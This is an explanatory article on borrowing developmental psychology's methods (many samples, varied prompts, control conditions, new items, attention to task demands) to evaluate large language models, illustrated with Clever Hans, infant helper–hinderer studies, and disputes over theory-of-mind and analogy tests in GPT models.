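# Applying the methods of developmental psychology to evaluating large language models

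## Frank's argument and its source in infant research

Developmental psychology studies how the human mind changes with age, especially in infancy and childhood. Large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply to users. Since 2023, several psychologists and computer scientists have proposed testing what these systems can do with the experimental methods that developmental psychologists use with children. The proposal covers what to ask, how often to ask it, what to compare the answers with and how much to conclude from them. Accepting it doesn't require believing that a language model resembles a child.

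Researchers who study infants and those who study language models both have to infer abilities they cannot observe directly. A psychologist cannot ask a nine-month-old whether it understands what another person is trying to do, and has to infer this from behaviour such as looking, reaching or fussing. Psychologists call an underlying ability of this kind a construct. One example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A language model will reply if asked how it reached an answer, but its explanation is also generated text, and a researcher would still have to find out whether it is true. Researchers therefore also have to infer the construct from the model's responses to items, which are the individual questions or problems in a test.

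That inference can be badly wrong even when the behaviour is impressive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, retells the case of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and seemed to read clocks and identify composers. He could do this even without his trainer, and in 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran careful controls and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been picking up small changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. As a test of arithmetic, the questions had almost no construct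 validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

Michael C. Frank, whose laboratory at Stanford University studies language learning and cognition in children, argued for bringing this kind of caution to language models. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, a two-page comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Frank (2023) grants that the models have remarkable capacities but writes that "it is unclear what abstractions support their behaviour". Counting illustrates the problem. Many young children, as Mitchell notes, learn to count before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities. A child who counts aloud to ten may have the concept of ten or may have memorised a string of words, and the counting sounds the same either way.

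In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Frank asks the reader to imagine first contact with an alien intelligence. A scientist would want to know whether the aliens have the same concepts as humans, whether they understand other minds and whether they can reason about cause and effect. Frank writes that developmental psychologists have been asking those questions for years about "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". The comparison is useful mainly because it removes an assumption people make about other adults. When an adult talks sensibly about other people's beliefs, listeners assume the adult understands what beliefs are, because they know roughly how adults come to talk that way. They would have no such grounds for assuming this about an alien. Mitchell makes the same point with a photograph of a monkey that appears to be smiling, an expression that signals terror in monkeys.

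Frank presents developmental methods as a complement to the standard computational approaches, and hopes they might also lead to insights about the nature of mind. The two fit together because computer scientists can examine a network's internal activity more fully than anyone can examine a baby's, but it helps to know first which ability to look for, and a behavioural experiment can narrow that down. Kosoy and colleagues (2023) made a similar case in *Comparing Machines and Children*, while trying classic child experiments on LaMDA, a Google language model. They single out new stimuli, which rule out answering from past experience, and control conditions, which reveal whether a child is relying on simple associations.

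### Ground rules for a claim about ability

Frank's practical advice comes from a Twitter thread of 4 April 2023. Frank called many, perhaps most, tests of large language models' "cognitive" abilities deeply flawed. The thread takes no position on whether the models have such abilities, but describes what anyone should do before claiming that they do or don't.

Frank proposed treating chat models as "non-human subjects" because outsiders could not reproduce what the models did. Users of ChatGPT could not fix the version of the model or the random numbers used in each reply, so they could not be sure of running the same computation twice. Psychologists have roughly the same problem when they study people.

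Much of the evidence then circulating consisted of single screenshots. Frank compares a single generation (one reply from a model) to one measurement of one person. Asking one passer-by a question about graph colouring, a standard puzzle in computer science, would not show whether people in general can solve NP-hard problems, a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. The reply might reflect the person's mood or the particular question, and a researcher cannot separate these from a general ability with only one observation.

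Hence the first rule: collect many generations for each item, and use many items for each construct. These do different jobs, as a little statistics makes clear. Suppose a researcher tests a model on *k* items and collects *n* generations for each. The average score then has a variance of about

*A*/*k* + *B*/(*kn*)

where *A* measures how much the model's success differs from item to item and *B* how much its replies to the same item differ from run to run. Thousands of generations will shrink the second term to nothing and leave the first exactly where it was. A researcher with a single item has learned a great deal about that item, whose peculiarities may have produced the result. Frank asked for dozens of generations and dozens of items at a bare minimum.

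Frank also wanted a range of prompts, because wording can affect the result. Whether children pass a test often depends on how the experimenter frames it, and adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" can change what a model does. A failure under one wording may come from task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) later studied these demands directly in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

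However much data researchers collect, they still need to argue that the task measures the construct. A researcher who reports that a model has theory of mind is inferring this from its answers to a particular set of questions about stories. Frank wanted researchers to state this inference explicitly and give reasons for thinking the task is a good measure, and complained that many claims about models come without such reasons. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) finds that claims about the psychology of language models still often lack this kind of evidence, even though models that pass theory-of-mind tests can fail after subtle changes to the story's wording.

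The fourth rule is to include a control condition, a version of the task that removes the feature requiring the ability under study and keeps everything else the same. Frank's example is the false-belief task, in which the subject must say what a character with mistaken information will think or do. For instance, someone puts an object in one place, and it is moved while they are away. The control replaces the person with a photograph taken before the object was moved. Both versions require the subject to keep track of an outdated record of the world, but only the first involves a mind. If a model does equally well on both, its score on the belief story is no evidence of a special ability to reason about minds. Frank concedes that good controls are hard to find, and describes even this one as "argued to be" similar in all other respects.

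Replies to the thread prompted two additions. First, test items should be absent from the model's training data, because a model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer without having the ability being tested, an issue usually called contamination. Second, researchers should vary the settings they can access, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, because a result that holds at only one setting can't be generalized to others.

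The case of Clever Hans is a useful test of the whole list. Hans answered many questions on several subjects, so he would have met any requirement for repeated and varied questions. Pfungst's controls were needed to expose the cue. But a control rules out only the explanation its designer had in mind, and a dispute over puppet experiments with babies shows how much trouble that can cause.

### The helper and the hinderer

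Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, tested whether babies too young to talk judge others by how they behave. Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet show set on a small hill. A wooden disc with googly eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up a steep slope and came back down. On the third try, either a helper pushed it to the top or a hinderer pushed it down. The infants watched the two episodes in turn until their attention fell off, and an experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer. At both ages they mostly reached for the helper.

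To test whether the infants simply liked things that go up, the researchers ran a control condition with new infants, in which the puppets pushed an eyeless block that never moved by itself and so gave no sign of wanting anything. These infants showed no preference. The researchers took the combined results as evidence that infants assess individuals by their behaviour towards others.

That control dealt with upward movement but not with the climber's bouncing. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed that in the original videos the climber bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top, but never after the hinderer pushed it. Infants might have been reaching for whichever puppet they associated with a cheerful event, without judging who had been kind to whom. Scarf and colleagues also suspected that infants disliked seeing the puppets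 collide. They removed the bounce and offered eight infants a choice between the helper and a neutral puppet that had passed the climber by, and seven chose the neutral one.

Their main experiment split 48 ten-month-olds into three groups of 16. The first group saw the climber bounce at the top after being helped, as in 2007. The second saw it bounce at the bottom after the hinderer's push, and the third saw it bounce both times. The helper was chosen by 12 of 16 infants in the first group, 4 of 16 in the second and 8 of 16 in the third. Most infants chose the character whose action came before the bounce, and they split evenly when the climber bounced both times. Infants who judge helping ought to prefer the helper in all three groups.

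These numbers are small. Scarf and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. On that test, the probability of getting 12 or more out of 16 by chance is 0.038. A two-tailed test doubles that probability, putting it above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence for a difference between the first two groups is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in eighty experiments.

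Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the 2012 show had changed more than the bounce. The original climber's pupils pointed up the hill throughout, but in the 2012 version they hung loose, so gravity made the climber look downhill much of the time. The original climber also slowed down on the way up, as if struggling, while the new one moved at a uniform speed and kept rising between the helper's pushes. Infants watching the 2012 version might therefore not have known that the climber wanted to reach the top, in which case they would have had no helping to judge. Hamlin showed infants of 6 to 11 months both teams' videos, then made new ones to test the effect of gaze against that of bouncing.

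| Videos | Climber's eyes | Bounce after help | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2007 study | Fixed uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| From Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | Fixed uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | Not fixed uphill | Yes | 12 of 25 |

Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced, and showed no reliable preference when it did not look uphill. These results suggest that the bounce is neither necessary nor sufficient for the preference, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 account. However, the difference between the two sets of new videos was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and the footage from Scarf and colleagues shows the same condition in which 12 of their 16 infants had chosen the helper. Such large differences between laboratories suggest that groups of 16 or 25 infants were too small to settle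 the question.

Later tests did not find the preference whose cause the two camps had debated for years. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice on procedure from Hamlin and showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months. Sixteen reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, ran the hill study in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object instead, 55.85% preferred the puppet that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier work had estimated, develops later or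 does not exist.

Infant research can offer evaluators of language models a practice of correction rather than a store of settled findings. The 2007 experiment was the most widely cited demonstration of social evaluation in infants, according to the replication project's description, but a test on this scale took 17 years to appear. Researchers think of a rival explanation, build the condition that would expose it and publish the result, which sometimes counts against their own earlier work. Hamlin and Frank both co-wrote the 37-laboratory study, according to Frank's list of publications. Mitchell considers such exchanges common in psychology and unfortunately rare in the evaluation of AI systems.

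Even the null result can be explained in more than one way. Wooden shapes with googly eyes may not convey helping to a baby. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research* (2022), Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues, including Frank and Hamlin, had already asked whether such simplified stimuli communicate abstract concepts to infants. Reaching may also be too crude a measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper in a different scene involving a ball, and suggests that looking may be more sensitive or less noisy than a single reach. It is still unclear whether infants evaluate helpers in their first year.

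## Checking success with control conditions and new items

Pfungst's approach to Clever Hans also works for language models. A researcher identifies a simpler strategy that would produce the right answers, then builds a control condition in which that strategy would produce wrong ones. If the model still succeeds in that condition, it was not relying on that strategy.

In a standard false-belief story, a bag contains popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. The model could reach the right answer, "chocolate", by working out what Sam knows or by repeating the label. To distinguish these, researchers write true-belief controls, which are matched stories in which Sam has no reason to be mistaken. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before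 reading the label. In another, the label is correct.

The table uses invented numbers to show what different strategies would score on a large set of such stories.

| Strategy | Wrong label, bag stays closed | Wrong label, Sam looks inside | Correct label, bag stays closed | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the label | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Assume Sam is wrong | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
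| Name the real contents | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess between the two words | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Work out what Sam believes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always repeats the label answers every false-belief story correctly but fails every story in which Sam looks inside, so it never gets both stories in a pair right. Averaging its scores across the three kinds of story would hide this, because the resulting 67% could be mistaken for a partial understanding of belief. The correct-label control doesn't detect label-repeating, but it does detect a model that assumes Sam is always wrong.

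### The dispute over theory of mind

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several OpenAI models 40 new false-belief tasks but included no true-belief controls. The May 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks, a January 2022 version solved 70%, and the newest model tested, GPT-3.5 (davinci-003), solved about 90%. Kosinski compared these results with the performance of children aged three and a half, six and nine, respectively.

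Within weeks of Kosinski's study, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman took two of its stories and altered each in four ways (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is still in the basket, even though he moved it himself.

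We would expect these errors from a model that repeats the label or assumes that characters in such stories are mistaken. But when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the model favoured chocolate there too. Ullman traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in the prompt, which illustrates why Frank wanted a range of prompts.

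Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't conclude that it knows 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised answers. Kosinski replied that eight altered versions of two stories can't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag version because it doesn't understand transparency. Both arguments have merit. A few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that a model tracks beliefs reliably, but estimating how often it does so requires controls on every item.

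Kosinski then added those controls in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, with popcorn and chocolate swapped, for example. Each of the eight stories has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model has to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

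The score of davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories to remove flaws that reviewers had found, and to 20% with the true-belief controls. The model had seemed to match nine-year-olds, but 20% is below the average for three-year-olds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds. The published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), gives the same 20% and 75%. In December 2023, *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) reported that davinci-003 fell from 90% to 35%, although Kosinski's November revision had already put the second figure at 20%. Despite these corrections, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still repeats the original claim that GPT-3.5 scored 93% and performed at the level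 of a nine-year-old.

The comparison with children is only approximate. Ivanova pointed out that no people had taken the tests used in the first version of Kosinski's paper. Kosinski took the children's ages from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, and he scored the models more strictly than is usual with children.

Strict scoring also complicates the fall itself. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability

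*p*¹⁶

A model that answered by coin flip would solve about one task in 65,000. One that was right 98% of the time would solve only 72% of tasks, close to GPT-4's score, and one that was right 90% of the time would solve 19%, close to davinci-003's. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are unlikely to be independent, but it means that a low total could come from scattered mistakes as well as from a shortcut. The best evidence for a shortcut is the pattern of errors. Ullman's examples are informative because GPT-3.5 was confidently wrong in the way that repeating the label would predict.

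### Why GPT-4's success was hard to read

By the time GPT-4 took the test, the stories and Ullman's alterations had been public for months. To guard against contamination, Kosinski had used stories written in August 2021 by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. The models' training data, according to Kosinski, dated from before September 2021. Ivanova nevertheless thought OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on the study's materials after their release, and judged the model's success uninformative. Outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed what data it used in the later stages of training.

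Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call one form of this problem "training away". They imagine a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and adds the correct answer each time it fails. Its score rises, but it never learns to multiply. A company that keeps updating a model on the questions it got wrong could produce the same illusion of progress. Writing new questions helps only until researchers send them to the model. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using openly available models that stay fixed after release.

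Kosinski answered the charge of memorisation by arguing that a model that remembered similar stories would still need something like theory of mind to adapt their endings to the controls and reversals. This argument is reasonable if the model had seen only classic false-belief stories, but weaker if it had also seen altered stories with the right answers attached, and Ullman had published several. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter on Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected explicit training because newer models had improved so suddenly. They asked for tasks with radically different patterns, since new names and objects in a familiar plot would not rule out such training.

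Larger studies have described the behaviour more clearly but haven't settled what produces it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a battery of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to detect faux pas, which are remarks that offend by accident. Faux pas was the only test on which LLaMA2, a model from Meta, did better than people. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the remark would offend, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory. The model may have been biased towards saying that people didn't know things, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

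The same study tested people on altered stories, which Ullman's original paper had not done. Ullman had assumed that people would cope with them easily. Hu and colleagues report that when Strachan and colleagues gave people such stories, the people also did worse, although still much better than the models. Ullman, now writing with Hu and Sosa, accepts that the alterations add difficulties of their own. GPT-3.5 is not the only model that has trouble with altered stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version of a harder task, about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded or altered versions.

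Hu and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to "have" theory of mind. Researchers who say that models have it mostly mean that the models give the answers people give, while those who deny it mostly mean that the models reach those answers by a different process. Both can be right about the same model. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the process. They compare a model with a high score to a robot that passes the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its forehead. The robot could pass because an engineer programmed it to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot.

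False-belief stories still dominate the field, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), but researchers now use true-belief stories for more than catching shortcuts. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a baseline to check that a model can follow a story before treating its failure on a false-belief story as evidence against theory of mind.

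### Analogies in invented alphabets

Varying the items helps check whether a model succeeded by reasoning or by drawing on similar examples. Mitchell's essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes "approximate retrieval", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for producing an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data. A model can do this without having seen the exact question, so removing copies of the test from the training data does not rule it out. The researcher has to change the items so much that similar examples no longer help, while keeping the required reasoning the same.

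Letter-string puzzles suit this kind of check well. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3 on puzzles like this and on other kinds of analogy. They also gave the letter-string puzzles to 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without specific training.

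But the ordinary alphabet appears in order all over the internet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled it and also changed some puzzles so that letters moved two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the amount of change more systematically by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven alphabets for each number. They also made alphabets out of symbols. Each prompt gave the invented alphabet in full. They first checked whether three GPT models could name the letter before or after a given one in the new order, and the models generally could. They gave the puzzles to these models and to 263 people.

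Lewis and Mitchell also altered Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing. In some they varied the position of the missing cell, which had always been at the bottom right, and in others they replaced the digits with symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The letter-string column covers only the simplest puzzles and averages results across the ordinary and invented alphabets.

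| | Letter strings | Original digit grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

On the simplest letter-string puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped when the alphabet changed, most sharply with symbols. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles because everyone did badly. With three extra complications, such as reversing the string or doubling its letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

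On the digit grids, both models scored higher than people on the original version but lost about 33 percentage points when the missing cell was moved. Replacing the digits made almost no difference, so the models were not just recalling familiar runs of numbers. The position may matter because a text-predicting model can continue the sequence when the missing cell is at the end, but has to go back when it is in the middle. GPT-4 correctly located the missing cell in all nine positions that Lewis and Mitchell tried, so it had not misread the format.

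In a third set of problems, the task was to choose which of two short stories was the better analogy to another. Lewis and Mitchell found in Webb and colleagues' data that GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. Swapping the order of the answers takes very little effort, and here this control revealed a difference of 28 percentage points.

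### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered the first results from shuffled alphabets in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They pointed out that a solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. This takes counting, which language models were known to do badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still miscount. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It often used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

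Contamination was again a possible explanation, since Hodel and West had published their puzzles before this GPT-4 version's training cut-off. Webb and colleagues tested for it in two ways. GPT-4 with code did just as well on a newly shuffled alphabet. An older version, whose training data predated the puzzles' publication, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Of GPT-4's errors with code, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

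This is good evidence that failure on the shuffled alphabets did not come from a general inability to draw analogies. It is weaker evidence that counting was the cause, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The version without code had to give only its answer. The version with code could reason at length first, and when it declined to answer, the researchers ran it again until it did. A cleaner comparison would have let GPT-4 reason at length without code. Lewis and Mitchell's finding that models could usually name the next letter also suggests that locating letters was not the whole difficulty, at least on the simplest puzzles. The counting explanation doesn't obviously apply to the digit grids, where the numbers and rules stayed the same and only the gap moved.

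Lewis and Mitchell tried two later versions of GPT-4 on the digit grids and found them no better, but they left testing models trained specifically for reasoning to future work. All these scores come from models from 2022 to early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to what a model can do today, but they show how new items can change the interpretation of a high score.

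### Whether the simpler explanation is likelier

Critics in these disputes often assume that if a shortcut could explain a model's success, researchers should accept that explanation. Morgan's canon is a version of this rule from animal psychology. It was proposed by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, and it says that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behavior. Pang and colleagues apply the canon to language models but concede that it may lack justification. Morgan did not defend it on grounds of simplicity. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes him as writing that "simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He gave the example of a canyon, which an earthquake would explain more simply than slow erosion.

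A little probability shows where simplicity does and doesn't help. Let *B* be the hypothesis that a model tracks beliefs, *S* the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut, and *D* the test result. Then

*P*(*B* | *D*) / *P*(*S* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *B*) / *P*(*D* | *S*)] × [*P*(*B*) / *P*(*S*)]

On an ordinary false-belief story, belief-tracking and label-repeating both predict the right answer, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and a right answer barely changes the odds between them. If Sam looks inside the bag, the predictions differ. With invented numbers, a belief-tracker might answer correctly 95% of the time and a label-repeater 5% of the time, so a right answer would multiply the odds in favour of belief-tracking by 19. A good control changes the likelihood ratio, and the calculation doesn't require label-repeating to start with better odds just because it is simpler. If it does start with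 better odds, there should be a reason, such as the many false-belief stories in a model's training data.

Frank's comment cites a 1998 essay on Morgan's canon by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober's later paper *Parsimony and models of animal minds* (2009) discusses a principle of conservatism, under which, if two models of an animal's mind fit the data equally well, the one that posits only lower-level states is preferable. The principle applies only when the fit is equal, and good controls are meant to make it unequal. Sober also connects parsimony with unification, the ability of one hypothesis to cover many results, and this can favour the richer explanation. A sceptic can explain one success by label-repeating, but needs another rule for the stories in which Sam looks inside and a third for the moved cat. After enough added rules, belief-tracking may be the simpler account. Contamination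 is a more serious rival explanation because it could account for success on every published variation at once.

Frank also cites Kominsky and colleagues, who consider a different kind of simplicity, that of the test materials. Their paper on infant research says that stripped-down scenes give experimenters more control and allow more precise inferences, but are less like what infants meet in everyday life. They consider the worries about validity well founded, but argue against dismissing results just because the scenes are artificial. Stories written for language models involve a similar trade-off. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story which adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. A child watching a puppet show would not read anything into this detail. A reader might wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam must be relying on the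 label, which leads to the wrong answer even if the reader understands beliefs well.

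## Checking failure with task demands and converging measures

Controls and new items guard against giving a model too much credit for success, but failure can be just as misleading. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they do not understand object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. Many later researchers disagree. As Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a young infant may forget about the toy, or may lack the coordination to uncover it and pick it up. In either case, the infant could fail the test despite knowing that the toy is still there.

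Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without presupposing a mind, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a very nervous student may be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that, although researchers who study people allow for both possibilities, those who study language models almost always use the distinction to question success.

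Removing a task demand differs from making a test easier. Hu and Frank point out that larger numbers make an arithmetic problem itself harder. Turning 7 + 5 into a story about apples doesn't change the arithmetic, but it adds a task demand because the child must also understand the story. If a child can do the sum but not the story version, the story caused the failure. A story can also help if its content is familiar.

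### Two ways to test the same ability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, so a researcher can test its grammar by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". The researcher could instead ask the model which word is most likely to come next, but then the model also has to interpret the question and report on the sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these approaches in six models and found that direct measurement generally gave similar or better results. They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

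Hu and Frank wanted to know whether task demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers tested four abilities, each in two ways.

| Ability | Example | Higher demands | Lower demands |
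|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the probability of the right word |
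| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

For word prediction, they measured the gap between the two methods as a difference in log probability. For the other abilities they used log odds. If a model scores *p* with lower demands and *q* with higher demands, the gap is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

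Suppose a small model scores 80% and 50%, and a large one 95% and 90%. In log odds, the gap between these invented scores is 1.39 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one. In percentage points the gap falls much further, from 30 to 5, partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Log odds allow for this by stretching the ends of the scale. The large model's lower score would have to be about 83% for the two models' log-odds gaps to be equal.

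The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank tested whether the effect of the method depended on model size. This interaction was significant for analogical reasoning (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, barely, grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The Pythia family was an exception. Its gaps stayed fairly flat in several comparisons, possibly because its models had trained on much less text.

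They also tested ten versions of the model OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the model performed well earlier in training when tested with the lower-demand methods. A researcher who used only the higher-demand methods would have concluded that the abilities appeared later than they did.

Free production and forced choice are harder to compare than these results suggest. A model that guesses will be right half the time when choosing between two options but almost never when writing its own answer, so guessing could explain some of the gap in weak models. On reflective reasoning, passing the forced choice also did not mean that the small models had solved the problem. They slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers much more strongly. The word-prediction and grammar results are better evidence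 of hidden knowledge, because word prediction involved no options to guess between and guessing at grammar would yield 50% under both methods.

Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. Psychologists can explain the demands on children in terms of memory or attention, but nobody has an equally good account of what makes a question demanding for a language model. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each question about language. Some of the test items were public before the models were trained, though they had no strong reason to expect this to help one method more than the other.

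A later study of speaking and understanding supports their explanation. Infants understand words before they can say them, and the usual explanations include the difficulty of controlling the mouth. *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in models trained on text alone and in models trained on text and images. The gap was smaller in models with more training. These models have no mouths to control, so part of the difficulty of production may come from having to select one specific word, whereas understanding usually means picking a response from a narrower range.

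### When direct measurement does worse

Reading off a model's probabilities is not always a purer test than asking it a question, as Pasternak (2026) found while studying emphasis in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-trained models on 282 pairs of this kind. Judged by their probabilities, all the models did better than chance, and the smaller ones did better this way than when asked to choose between the sentences. But some of the larger models, all from Google's Gemma 4 family, did far better when asked.

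Pasternak suspected that models rarely emphasise words without being asked to, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them less clear. If so, stranger markings should reduce accuracy more for the probability method than for the question method. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols around the emphasised word. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with the probability method.

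*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports lower scores from direct probabilities in nearly all the models it covers. It studies scalar inference, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". But questions have problems too. For example, Lewis and Mitchell found that answer order had an effect with story analogies. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may choose by position, in which case its accuracy measures that preference instead of its knowledge of grammar.

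### Giving models the same practice as people

Task demands can also distort a comparison if people get help that models do not. In sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But according to Ivanova, the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every response, while the models had seen each sentence without any context.

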